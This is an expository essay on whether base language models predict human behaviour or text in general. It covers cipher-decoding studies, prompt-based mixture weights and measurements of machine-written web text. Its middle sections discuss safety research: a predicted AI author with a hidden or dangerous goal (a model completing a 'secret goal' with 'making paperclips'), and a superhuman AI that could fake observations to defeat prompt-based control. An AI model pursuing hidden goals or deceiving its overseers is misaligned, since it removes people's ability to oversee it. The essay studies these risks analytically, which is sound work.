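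This dispute matters less to someone who only needs a base model's probabilities. Suppose one model predicts "snow" by emulating a depot worker and another by modeling the weather. If they are equally accurate, they give the word the same probability. They could differ in situations the corpus doesn't cover, where the model that emulates people seems more likely to continue in a human way. An optimizer can push a model into such situations, so how a base model makes its predictions may matter more when it is used as a reference policy.

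### The simulator account

Yudkowsky ends by denying that GPTs are either imitators or "simulators". The latter term comes from *Simulators*, an essay by janus, a writer then working at the AI safety company Conjecture. Janus starts from how a predictor generates text. The model gives probabilities for the next token, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the model predicts again from the longer text. Repeating this moves the text forward one step at a time, much as the laws of physics move the world forward from one moment to the next.

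Janus distinguishes the model from the things it simulates, which the essay calls simulacra, much as the laws of physics are distinct from the people and rocks they govern. A model that continues a customer support log may write the customer's complaint, the agent's apology, the time of each message and the line "Agent has left the chat". The customer and the agent have conflicting goals, while the timestamps and the closing line have none. The same network produces all of this text, so it makes little sense to ask whether the network itself shares the customer's goal of getting a refund.

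The essay's general thesis is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. A better predictor doesn't have to produce more skillful agents, because it also gets better at predicting foolish agents and things that aren't agents, like the weather. It also doesn't have to produce true statements, and a model that always did would predict fiction and celebrities' posts poorly. Janus adds that many individual predictions don't correspond to anyone's action. For example, a model that predicts the year in a timestamp is predicting something about the state of the world.

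Behavior cloning is an existing term for training a system to reproduce a demonstrator's actions. Janus accepts the term for the pretraining of language models, provided that it is ["the behavior of a universe that is cloned, not of a single demonstrator"](S8).

The models differ from a clone of one person in two ways. They have to continue situations that nobody recorded, because most prompts appear nowhere in the training text. They can also do better than the examples they learned from. For this second point, Janus cites the Decision Transformer, which learned from records of random behavior and still matched the best methods of its time for learning from recorded data.

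The simulator account and the predictor argument are closer than Yudkowsky's last line suggests. As a commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out, *Simulators* is about a model that learns how text develops, not one that simulates people in detail. Another commenter defended the word "imitator" as a practical guide. Thinking of a model as an imitator suggests that it will struggle with whatever is rare online, such as code for an obscure variant of an algorithm, and this matched the commenter's experience. Knowing that the model predicts tokens doesn't help anyone guess whether it can write that code.

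The account's main limitation is that it describes which continuations a model can produce, but not how likely each one is. Given the opening words of a page about late parcels, a model could simulate a person writing a complaint or a program generating spam, and the account doesn't explain how the model divides its probability between them.

### Embers of Autoregression

If base models are models of text, how often a text appears online should affect what a model produces, even when frequency is irrelevant to the task. In *Embers of autoregression* (autoregression is another name for next-token prediction), McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this on five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. They argued that researchers should study a system by asking what problem it developed to solve, just as biologists explain back pain by noting that the human spine evolved from that of four-legged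 animals.

Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "changed" becomes "punatrq". Each coded message has exactly one correct decoding, and how common that decoding is in English should make no difference. By Bayes' rule, however,

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

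where the input is the coded message and the output is the decoded one. A model that had mastered the cipher would give the first factor on the right a value of zero for every wrong decoding. A real model is never quite certain, so the second factor, the general probability of the output, can tip the balance.

Suppose the coded word is "punagrq", which stands for "chanted" and differs by one letter from the code for "changed". Suppose also, with odds invented for illustration, that the letters favor "chanted" by 10 to 1 but the rest of the sentence makes "changed" 50 times as likely. The model will then prefer "changed" by 5 to 1. GPT-4 made this mistake when the correct answer was that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", writing that they were changed. On sentences where an unlikely word had replaced a likely one, it gave the more ordinary version more often than the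 correct one.

To measure the effect, McCoy and colleagues took sentences from a news site and made improbable versions by replacing some words with unlikely ones and then shuffling the word order. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13 percent of the improbable ones.

The size of the shift also mattered. Puzzle forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, so it is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common. GPT-4 got at least half of the messages right for each of these three shifts and fewer than 3 percent for every other shift. When it failed, it often produced a famous quotation, such as Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The preprint, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), also reports errors in which the answer included words about ciphers from the instructions.

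A person who can decode a shift of 13 can presumably decode a shift of 12, so this pattern of skill seems to reflect what the internet contains. But McCoy and colleagues did not test people, and they note that people also find probable sentences easier to process. The models were also post-trained, so the experiment is indirect evidence about base models. The effect would appear even if people had written the entire corpus, so the experiment supports the view that these are models of text more than it supports any claim about text without a human author.

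These accuracy figures are out of date. Even then, GPT-4 did much better when it worked step by step or could run code, and the researchers claimed only that some cases were harder for the models than others, not that any were impossible. Later in 2024, the same team tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Its accuracy on a shift of 13 ranged from 47 percent for the least probable sentences to 92 percent for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks had largely closed, but it reappeared on harder versions. For example, o1 did as well with a shift of 12 as with a shift of 13 when the answer was a probable sentence, but worse when it was improbable. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first, though it got nearly all of both right.

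Researchers still use the distinction. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which presents a method for writing better instructions for models, found larger gains on rare shifts than on common ones. The models it tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, were already old by then.

### Five kinds of text process

If the next word depends on more than the writer, it helps to sort text by what produced it. A text process is whatever causes a text to be in the corpus: a person, a program, a template, another model, or a chain of these. The table gives an example of each from the late parcel case.

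| Text process | Example | What mostly determines the words |
|---|---|---|
| People writing freely | A customer's angry forum post | The customer's knowledge, mood and habits |
| People reporting facts they did not choose | A depot worker's entry on the tracking page | What happened to the parcel |
| People filling templates | An agent's stock apology with a name added | The template's author, and how often agents use it |
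| Programs | Automatic status updates; spam pages about refunds | Code and the data it receives |
| Other language models | A generated help article | The other model's probabilities and its prompt |

Likely text is closest to likely human behavior when people write freely, because the writing is itself the behavior. Even then, the two differ because of reporting bias and people's choices about what to publish.

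When people report facts, a model's probabilities for the text describe the events reported rather than the people writing. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives an example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors who don't understand a new disease record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. To predict the fever reliably, a model needs something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors don't have. If the model gives "fever" a probability of 60 percent, that is an estimate of how often such patients develop one, not of how many doctors would expect it. Recording a symptom is human behavior, but the likely text here differs from what people know or would guess.

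Templates make some wording more common in a corpus than it is in what people compose themselves. Suppose a manager writes one apology, customer service agents paste it into 9,000 replies, and the agents write another 1,000 apologies themselves. If all 10,000 reach the corpus, an accurate model gives the stock wording a probability of 90 percent. That is a correct forecast of what agents send, but it is little evidence of what an agent would write without the template.

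The difference is greatest for programs. A program can print the same line 500 times or list thousands of serial numbers in order, which a person would almost never do. But after the right opening, such text may be by far the most likely continuation. How much this matters depends on how much of this text remains in the training data after filtering.

Text from other language models is harder to classify as human or nonhuman. Those models learned largely from people, so their output mostly resembles human writing, but how often particular phrases or ideas appear in it also depends on the models' training and prompts. People and models can also influence each other. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes how a model might find a good way to explain a formula, which people might then learn and repeat in papers and blogs. The next model would train on those papers and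 blogs, where people wrote the explanation but a model came up with it.

Code that people write belongs with other human-written text. It falls between free writing and the reporting of facts, because the programmer chooses the approach, the names and the comments, while the programming language and its libraries fix much of the rest. Published code tends to be the version that finally worked, so training data contains fewer of the failed attempts that take up much of a programmer's day. Code that a build tool generates belongs with the output of programs, and code that an AI assistant writes belongs with the output of language models, even if a programmer publishes it under their own name.

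## The view that a prompt can pick out the human part

A third, middle view is that a base model is a model of everything that produces text, but a good prompt turns it into a model of people for the purpose at hand. People always give a base model some text to continue, and that text contains a lot of evidence about its source. The corpus mixes several kinds of text process, but if the context is a conversation that only people would have, spam pages and tracking updates have almost no influence on what comes next.

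### How context changes the mixture weights

Every text in a corpus comes from some text process, so one can write the probability of the next token as a weighted sum:

P(next | context) = sum over processes k of w(k | context) × P(next | context, k)

The last factor is the probability of the token in text from process k alone. The mixture weight w(k | context) is the probability that process k produced the text, given what it contains so far. By Bayes' rule,

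w(k | context) = w(k) × P(context | k) / (sum over processes j of w(j) × P(context | j))

where w(k) is the share of process k before any context. If there are only two processes, human and nonhuman, dividing one weight by the other cancels the denominator:

nonhuman odds after context = nonhuman odds before × P(context | nonhuman) / P(context | human)

Suppose that 10 percent of texts are nonhuman, so the odds that a given text is nonhuman are 1 to 9. The context is 50 tokens of a customer's chat about a late parcel, and each token's log-probability is on average 0.1 nat higher under the human part, which makes the token about 1.1 times as likely. Over 50 tokens this adds up to 5 nats, a factor of about 148, which lowers the odds to about 1 to 1,300 and the nonhuman share to about 0.075 percent. After 100 such tokens, the share would be about one in 200,000. These figures are illustrative,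 but they show why the view is attractive, since differences too small to notice in any one word can add up to strong evidence within a paragraph.

This view comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay the same. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed that the model infers a hidden concept behind the prompt. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved a version of this idea for prompts of limited length. They treat the pretraining distribution as a mixture of tasks, and the prompt as a string of examples of one of them. The prompt's probability under a wrong task, relative to its probability under the right one, shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The rate depends on the KL divergence between the right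 task and the closest other task. The guarantee requires the right task to have some minimum weight in the mixture and the tasks to be far enough apart.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model up to 128 yes-or-no answers in the voice of a character it would not normally adopt, such as a psychopath, and modeled its next answer with the same sum of prior log odds and evidence. On held-out data, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. The probability of the character's answers stayed low at first, then rose suddenly and leveled off, as the formula implies.

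But each example added less evidence than the one before, so the total grew as the number of examples raised to a power below one. If the tokens in the parcel chat behaved like that, with an invented power of 0.7, then 50 tokens would count as about 15. The nonhuman share would be 2.3 percent instead of 0.075 percent, and reaching the lower figure would take about 270 tokens. Bigelow and colleagues tested small post-trained models and counted examples, not tokens, so their results don't establish the right power for a base model. They do suggest that the simple calculation overstates how quickly the nonhuman share falls.

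Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exact Bayesian updating. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a model that extends the data with its own samples should, on average, end up with the prediction it started with. They found violations in three experiments and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The mixture formula therefore holds exactly for the corpus, where it follows from the rules of probability, but only approximately for a trained model, and the difference is a kind of prediction error.

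### Conditioning a predictor on human authors

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, built a safety proposal on this idea. They compare a language model to a predictor of what a camera will show, where the camera stands for the whole procedure that turns the world into training data. A prompt is then an observation, from which the model infers the most likely state of the world and predicts what else the camera would show.

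"Conditioning Predictive Models" proposes to get useful work out of very capable models by writing prompts that make a human the most likely author of the text that follows. It argues that asking such a model to write as an AI would be dangerous because the AI it predicts may not be safe, while text written exclusively by people, even fairly unusual people, is likely to be fairly safe. It therefore recommends prompts that describe a situation in which people have done the work, such as one where researchers have made progress on AI safety.

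One of their examples shows how much the apparent source matters. Given only the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", a version of GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution exists, which is what most articles with that title would contain. When they presented the same heading as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction to a purported full solution. They point out that nobody can tell from this whether it was the model's best attempt. The model had also been post-trained. They suggest tagging training documents with their web address and date, so that a prompt can specify the source as well as the words.

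The proposal resembles behavior cloning of particular people, since both aim for output that only people would produce. But there is little reason to expect an imitator to do better than the people it copies. A conditioned predictor might do better, because it can predict people who are not in its data, such as a team that has worked on a problem for a year longer than any real team. Neither method can safely produce something that no conceivable person or group could have written.

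Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model that can infer a human author from a prompt can also infer an AI author. They had another version of GPT-3.5 write an article on the future of AI, which ended with the statement that "an AI writer" had written it. When they put the question of authorship at the top instead, the model answered "Sophia". They suggest that the model may have taken its own prose as evidence of an AI author, or that a line about authorship so late in an article is typical of AI writing. Post-training may also have taught the model to call itself an AI.

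A prompt that asks for outstanding work makes the problem worse, because it adds weight to whichever process in the mixture most often produces such work. For example, an exceptionally strong chess game recorded in 1990 almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer.

A prompt could include details that make AI authors less likely, such as a disaster that destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But a prompt can only supply observations, and Hubinger and colleagues assume that an AI far more capable than people could fake any observation. If so, no prompt can lower the probability of such an author below the probability the model gave, before reading the prompt, to such an AI already existing. An unlikely prompt can raise it much higher. If that initial probability is 1 in 10,000, and people would bring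 about what the prompt describes with a probability of 1 in a million, the AI is the likelier source by about 100 to 1. This lower limit applies only to an author that can fake any observation. Enough context can in principle make the probability of a less capable author, such as a spam program, as small as one likes.

Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, in late 2025, that he thought experience had borne out the argument that training on prediction alone produces a predictor and not an agent with its own goals, even after a great deal of scaling. He still expected more capable models to draw less on characters from fiction about AI and more on their own guesses about how real superintelligent systems behave. A commenter objected that the characters in pretraining data are human-level and that reaching anything else would take a lot of selection. Hubinger agreed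 about the amount of selection but expected developers to apply it. They disagree about what happens under heavy optimization, but neither disputes that ordinary prompts mostly lead to human-level characters.

### Predicting demonstrators or web text

In an online discussion of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a commenter called Jozdien argued that conditioning an ordinary predictive model with a prompt is safer than training it further. The prompted model's output still reflects a fairly accurate picture of the world, Jozdien argued, while further training distorts that picture in ways that are hard to foresee. Paul Christiano countered that if the aim is to predict people, developers could instead train the model on demonstrations that people write for the purpose.

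Christiano replied that almost all the differences people were pointing to already appear with supervised fine-tuning. He couldn't see any important safety property that predicting internet text has and predicting human demonstrators lacks, and said the idea felt to him like magical thinking. If anything, he saw more danger in web text, because someone can condition a web-text model on a future AI having written the document, or ask it which action leads to a given result. He considered both uses radically less safe than predicting demonstrations collected in a lab.

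Jozdien answered that training has side effects. A model trained to make conversations more polite predicts a world like ours in which people are nicer, rather than the actual world, and since politeness goes along with many other things, its other predictions may shift too. Jozdien was not very confident in this view and accepted that it also applied to supervised fine-tuning. Christiano wanted to see the argument for catastrophic risk spelled out, or direct evidence for it.

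Other participants defended web text for different reasons. One pointed out that base models learn from vast amounts of text, whereas preference training uses comparatively little data from raters who may share a bias. Another distinguished a predictor that is simulating a liar from a model that training has made deceptive. Log loss penalizes the predictor for any departure from accurate prediction, so training doesn't push it to skew its probabilities toward a goal. But this participant agreed with Christiano about demonstrations, and worried only about fine-tuning that doesn't amount to well-calibrated prediction of human demonstrators. Christiano granted that rewarding whatever evaluators like is risky, since a model may find harmful ways to please them.

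Christiano seems to be right on the narrow question, because choosing who writes the training text reduces composition mismatch more directly than relying on a prompt to select the right authors. But demonstrations are scarce, which leaves more room for prediction error in situations they don't cover. The advantage also depends on people writing the demonstrations themselves, and they can easily use a language model instead, as the Taobao agents did when they sent its drafts unchanged.

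### Nonhuman text in human formats

The parcel example assumed a gap of 0.1 nat per token between human and nonhuman text. That may be reasonable for a list of serial numbers, which looks nothing like a chat. But much nonhuman text is made to stand in for human text. Shops design chatbots to talk like human agents, spam programs copy customer reviews, and language models learned to write from people. If the gap is only 0.01 nat, 50 tokens of context reduce the nonhuman share from 10 percent to 6.3 percent. If a program repeats a human apology word for word, the apology helps distinguish the two sources only if one uses it more often than the other. And if the context is more likely under the nonhuman part by 0.1 nat per token, as a flawless and very courteous complaint might be, the same 50 tokens raise the share from 10 percent to 94 percent.

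*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) shows how developers can deliberately make machine-written text harder to distinguish from human text. The researchers used a language model to write the opening messages of conversations in the voice of human users. Some messages broke character, for example by refusing a request or describing the writer as an AI, so the researchers had another model find them for removal. This filtering makes sense for the experiment, but it also removes the clearest signs that a machine wrote the remaining messages. If a pretraining corpus contained messages like these, a prompt in the voice of a human user would do little to exclude them.

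Context therefore removes the nonhuman text least likely to mislead anyone and leaves the closest imitations of human text. Suppose the nonhuman 10 percent consists of 9 percent spam and logs, with a gap of 0.1 nat, and 1 percent dialogue written by language models, with a gap of 0.01 nat. After 50 tokens, the nonhuman share is about 0.74 percent, ten times the figure in the original example, and language models account for about nine-tenths of it. This agrees with the theorem of Wies and colleagues, in which the closest alternative determines the guaranteed rate.

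If a chatbot's replies match a human agent's in every respect, it makes no difference which of them the model is predicting. Close copies do harm when the two look alike in the context but diverge afterwards. For instance, the chatbot may repeat the same wording indefinitely, while an agent would lose patience.

### What a prompt suggests about who wrote it

A prompt is also evidence about what kind of person or program wrote it. A researcher might begin a prompt with "The following is a real conversation between a customer and a human agent," but real transcripts seldom include this sentence. It is probably more common in test prompts, synthetic dialogue and fiction, so using it could increase the nonhuman share. This may also partly explain why descriptions of the participants barely changed base models' predictions in Psych-201.

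Hubinger and colleagues discuss an extreme version. If a prompt describes something improbable enough, the most likely explanation is that someone made it up to get an answer out of a model, and the training data probably contains examples of people doing this. The model might then continue by predicting a longer prompt, or the next entry in a database of prompts. They expect developers to solve this, because a model that only extends its prompts is useless, but they doubt that anyone can keep a capable model from detecting that its input is a prompt.

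Chat formats point more openly to a nonhuman author, since they usually label one speaker as an AI assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe pretraining as teaching a model a distribution over characters, including real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. In their account, post-training and then the conversation shift probability among these characters. They report that internal features associated with chatbots, such as Amazon's Alexa, are often active when a model acts as an assistant.

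Marks and colleagues also describe a case where researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", the standard goal of a dangerous AI in stories and thought experiments. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, and think the model drew on characters from its pretraining data. People wrote most of those stories, but people write about things they would never do, so a prompt could succeed completely in picking out human authors and still lead to behavior that no person would engage in.

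### Small weights under repetition and selection

A nonhuman share of 0.075 percent hardly matters for ordinary use. A pollster who wants to know how customers respond to an apology can ignore one continuation in 1,300. The share matters more to someone who draws many continuations and keeps only the best. With 1,300 draws, the chance of including at least one nonhuman continuation is about 62 percent, and if the scoring method gives it the top score, it will be the one kept.

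Hubinger and colleagues argue that if each run has an independent probability p of predicting a dangerous AI author, a user can expect to meet one after about 1/p runs. They note that repetition adds no risk if the model has already settled whether the author is an AI, because every run then goes the same way, even if the user has no idea which way that is. This exception doesn't cover spam and chatbot text. The model has learned that both exist and is uncertain about the source, so each new sample is another chance to produce nonhuman text.

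Reinforcement learning selects much more strongly than this, and the penalty for moving entirely into a component with a weight of 0.075 percent is at most about 7 nats. The optimized model can also undo the prompt's effect, because it writes part of its own context. If it follows the parcel chat with 50 tokens that are each 0.1 nat more likely under the nonhuman part, the nonhuman share returns to 10 percent, and another 50 such tokens raise it to 94 percent. The reference policy then mostly predicts nonhuman text and gives high probability to whatever a program would write next.

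## How much of the training text no person wrote

The calculations of mixture weights above assumed that 10 percent of texts are nonhuman, which is an invented figure. Nobody seems to have measured the real share for an entire pretraining corpus. Researchers have measured particular kinds of text, such as machine translations and pages written by language models, and a few developers have published counts of what they filter out and what they add. Most of these figures are for English and open corpora. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) complain in *What's In My Big Data?* that companies behind models like GPT-4 disclose very little about their training data.

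### Patents, templates and copies

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, contains 365 million English documents from a single month of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of the web. Its developers wanted only natural English, so they dropped lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages to which a language detector assigned less than a 99 percent probability of being English. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* and found that patents.google.com supplied more of its text than any other website.

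That site uses machine translation to put foreign patents into English. Many older patents are scans that software converted to text, misspelling some words and missing others. Some patents went through both processes, so the translation software was working from text that already contained errors.

C4 has about 90,700 of these patents, and 10.6 percent come from offices that require a language other than English, mainly in Japan, China and South Korea. Dodge and colleagues call this an upper bound on translations, because many offices also accept translations from applicants. But the figure leaves out the European Patent Office and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which accept several languages. One of the audit's examples is a scanned German patent from WIPO. If every patent from those two bodies were also a translation, the share would be 18 percent.

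The patents make up only about one in 4,000 documents in C4, and the 10.6 percent of them that may be translations make up about one in 38,000. They rank first among C4's sources because patents are long and because C4 draws on so many sites that none supplies much of the total.

Copying is much more common. Elazar and colleagues looked for exact duplicates in ten corpora. In OSCAR, another web corpus, the most repeated text begins "In order to login you must be registered" and appears 1.8 million times, or in about one document in 240. In RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model, the most repeated text is an entry from an index of plant names, with 214,000 copies. The entry includes the line "Published in null", the kind of text a program prints when a database field is empty.

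Software presumably printed the login notice on many pages, so, like the stock apology discussed earlier, the notice is far more common in the corpus than in what people write. But a person may have written the text that was duplicated, so a count of duplicates measures only how much was copied. About half of the documents in RedPajama are duplicates, as are more than 60 percent of those in The Pile, whose developers deliberately included some sources several times.

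Generated pages that differ slightly are harder to count than exact duplicates. C4 has no exact duplicates, but Elazar and colleagues found clusters of generated pages in it by looking for document lengths far more common than neighboring lengths. One cluster came from a phone lookup site that used the same template for every number. Others were snippets of JavaScript or the same keywords in different orders, probably meant to attract search engines. In The Pile, nearly 1 percent of documents were exactly 8,194 characters long because they came from a set of program-generated math problems that had been cut to that length.

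This method works only when a template produces pages of equal length. A template that inserts company names of different lengths would leave no such spike. The audit therefore shows that generated pages remain after filtering, but not how many.

### Machine-translated pages

In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) took sentences from web crawls made between late 2017 and early 2020 and grouped those that were translations of one another. The groups contained 6.4 billion distinct sentences in 90 languages, and 57.1 percent of these sentences were in groups covering three or more languages.

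The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations were. On an automatic measure of quality, translations averaged 74.5 points when a sentence existed in two languages and 68.3 when it existed in eight or more. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machines produced most of the translations of sentences that appeared in many languages. They also searched the web for a sample of these sentences, all short and in English. Most came from articles that take little expertise to write, such as six tips for new boat owners, and were probably published to earn advertising money.

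The 57.1 percent is a share of sentences that have at least one translation, not of the whole web. In English, only 9.4 percent of distinct sentences had one, compared with 17.5 percent in French. These figures include originals as well as translations. The boat owners' article seems to have started in English and been translated into other languages, so the machine-translated share of English text was probably well below 9.4 percent.

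The share of text that no person wrote can be far higher in smaller languages. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a multilingual relative of C4. At least 29.8 percent of the documents appeared to be machine-translated, and another 21.9 percent were in Hebrew. Only 42.2 percent were good Yiddish from sources the researchers had validated. A base model trained on this text could therefore learn much of its Yiddish from whichever translation program was popular when the pages were published.

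Newer machine translations are also harder to detect. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) explains that modern systems write more fluently, which makes old signs such as repeated words and rigid syntax less reliable. Human checkers can also disagree widely. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a collection of multilingual corpora, fluent speakers of 23 languages marked documents that seemed unnatural, including keyword lists, boilerplate and obvious machine translation. Of the two people who checked Czech, one marked 34 percent of the text and the other marked 1 percent.

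### What filters remove from a crawl

Raw crawls contain much more text that no person wrote than finished corpora do. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give counts for each step in preparing the web pages for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls, the last from the end of 2024.

Simple rules first removed pages from known spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long, repetitive or full of symbols, pages with common spam phrases, and pages in languages other than English. About 38.7 billion documents remained. Much of the other 85 percent was presumably ordinary writing in other languages, not junk. Because the rules depend on a page's address and surface features, spam in clean sentences can get through if its site isn't on the blocklist, and so can a fluent machine translation.

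The next step removed exact copies, many of which existed because crawlers had visited the same page repeatedly. This cut the total by two-thirds, to 12.8 billion documents. Ettinger and colleagues then removed near-copies, such as an article that several sites had published with different headers, and kept the most recently crawled version of each. That left 9.8 billion. Both steps depend on shared wording, so they would catch most of the phone lookup pages but miss a thousand help articles that a language model had each worded differently.

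Finally, they removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 English words, keeping at least one occurrence of each. This removed 14 percent of the remaining text but few whole documents, leaving 9.7 billion documents. The method works well on long footers and legal notices, but a stock phrase such as "We are sorry for the delay" is too short to qualify, so it usually stays wherever it appears.

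Removing duplicates can make a corpus more representative of what people compose but less representative of what they do. In the earlier example, customer service agents sent 10,000 apologies, of which 9,000 were copies of one a manager wrote. If each reply is a separate document and only one copy of the stock apology survives, its share falls from 90 percent to 0.1 percent. A model trained on that corpus would be better at predicting how agents write their own apologies, but would greatly underestimate how often they paste in the manager's.

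Filters also discard human writing, and they do so unevenly. C4's developers removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues estimated that this removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. In a sample of the removed pages, only about 31 percent fell into largely sexual categories. This uneven removal adds to composition mismatch.

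After these steps, Ettinger and colleagues sorted the pages by topic and gave each one a quality score. In one of their examples, they discard the lowest-scoring 40 percent of a topic and use the top 5 percent seven times. The final training mix contained about 3.15 billion distinct web documents, or one for every 80 in the original crawls.

The quality score came from a small classifier trained on examples of good text. One set of examples came from ELI5, where Reddit users explain things to each other in simple terms. The other three, OpenHermes, UltraChat and WildChat, were collections of chatbot material, much of it written by language models. The classifier may therefore give higher scores to pages that read like a chatbot's answer, though Ettinger and colleagues don't report whether it does. Most of their crawls predate ChatGPT, so people probably wrote most of the high-scoring pages,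 but the same classifier might select much more machine-written text from a crawl made in 2026.

### Code

Code from GitHub makes up 6.89 percent of the tokens in Olmo 3's main training mix. The developers had 137 billion tokens of this code and used each about three times, for a total of 409 billion.

Nobody knows how much of this code people wrote. Elazar and colleagues give examples of generated files in other corpora. The Pile contains many 20-token metadata files that the Unity game engine creates automatically. The longest document in The Stack, a corpus of code, is a data file of 26 million tokens, which almost certainly nobody typed. Olmo 3's code comes from a collection selected for its educational value, which probably excludes most such files. But a well-commented program written by an AI assistant might look educational enough to be included.

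### Pages written by language models

The best-known estimates of AI-written web text come from detectors, which are models trained to tell human and machine writing apart. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) of the Pew Research Center applied a detector called Open Pangram to 490,000 English pages, 10,000 from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. In the last snapshot, 10 percent of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was 35 percent.

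In early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, the detector flagged 1.1 percent of pages on .com sites and 0.6 percent on .edu sites. Few people then had access to a model that could write a convincing page, so nearly all of these flags were probably mistakes. A commercial version of the detector also flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT, according to the methodology the Pew Research Center published with the study.

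The effect of such mistakes can be calculated from

share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

where p is the true share of AI pages, s is the share of those pages that the detector catches, and f is the share of human pages that it flags by mistake. If f is 1 percent and the detector catches every AI page, then 10 percent flagged means that 9.1 percent of pages are really AI-written. If it catches only 80 percent of them, the true share is 11.4 percent, and if it catches half, 18.4 percent. By 2026, missed pages could therefore distort the estimate more than false alarms could. For early 2023 it is the other way around. The detector flagged 1.6 percent of .com pages then, and about two-thirds of those flags were probably false.

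Other studies report higher figures, largely because they count different things. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that about 35 percent of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They used monthly samples of English-language sites from the Internet Archive, as The Decoder reports in *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Pew also reports 35 percent, but for all pages since late 2022, including those from months when few people used language models. If AI writing has kept spreading, the share among the newest pages should be higher. Pew's figure also depends on the 10 to 15 percent of pages that carry a publication date in their code, and those may not be typical.

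*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, puts the share at 50 percent. It covers only English articles and lists that have a publication date and a label telling search engines that the page is an article. Graphite counts an article only if it is mainly AI-written, a stricter test than Pew's that should lower the figure. The figure is still higher than Pew's, probably because of how Graphite selected pages. Companies publish many such articles to attract visitors from search engines, and a language model makes them very cheap to produce.

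Some invented numbers show how these percentages could all be right. Suppose the web has 1,000 pages, 730 of them from before ChatGPT. Language models wrote 95 of the 270 newer pages. The newer pages include 100 articles, and language models wrote 50 of those. The AI share is then 9.5 percent of all pages, 35 percent of newer pages and 50 percent of newer articles.

Graphite's three detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4 and 1.8 percent of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-generated. On average, each missed fewer than 2 percent of test articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. But Graphite used simple prompts to produce those articles and didn't test drafts that a person had rewritten.

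The most careful attempt to correct for detector errors also gives a much higher figure than Pew's for the web as a whole. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They analyzed 5.1 million pages in all languages, from crawls between 2019 and August 2026, using Open Pangram on every page and a second detector on English ones. To correct the results, they estimated how often each detector errs on different kinds of page, using texts of known origin and crawls from before 2022.

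That is more than twice Pew's 10 percent, though it was measured a month later and with one of the same detectors. Differences in language can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Part of it may arise because they left out pages with under 500 characters of main text, such as login and navigation pages. If detector errors alone were responsible, Open Pangram would have to miss about three-fifths of AI-written pages. The true figure for English pages could therefore be well above 10 percent, but the gap between the two studies makes it hard to be confident in either number.

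The increase also varies across sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how many well-connected domains link to them. In the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union's site, 11.6 percent of pages contained AI text. In the least central group, mostly small businesses, local organizations and personal sites, 27.5 percent did. Bestvater and colleagues found that the detector flagged about one in ten .com pages but only about one in a hundred .edu and .gov pages.

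Graphite reports that the AI share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find that the AI share of all pages is rising by about 8 percentage points a year, faster than before. These results are compatible because new articles, half of them AI-written, raise the overall share as long as it is below half.

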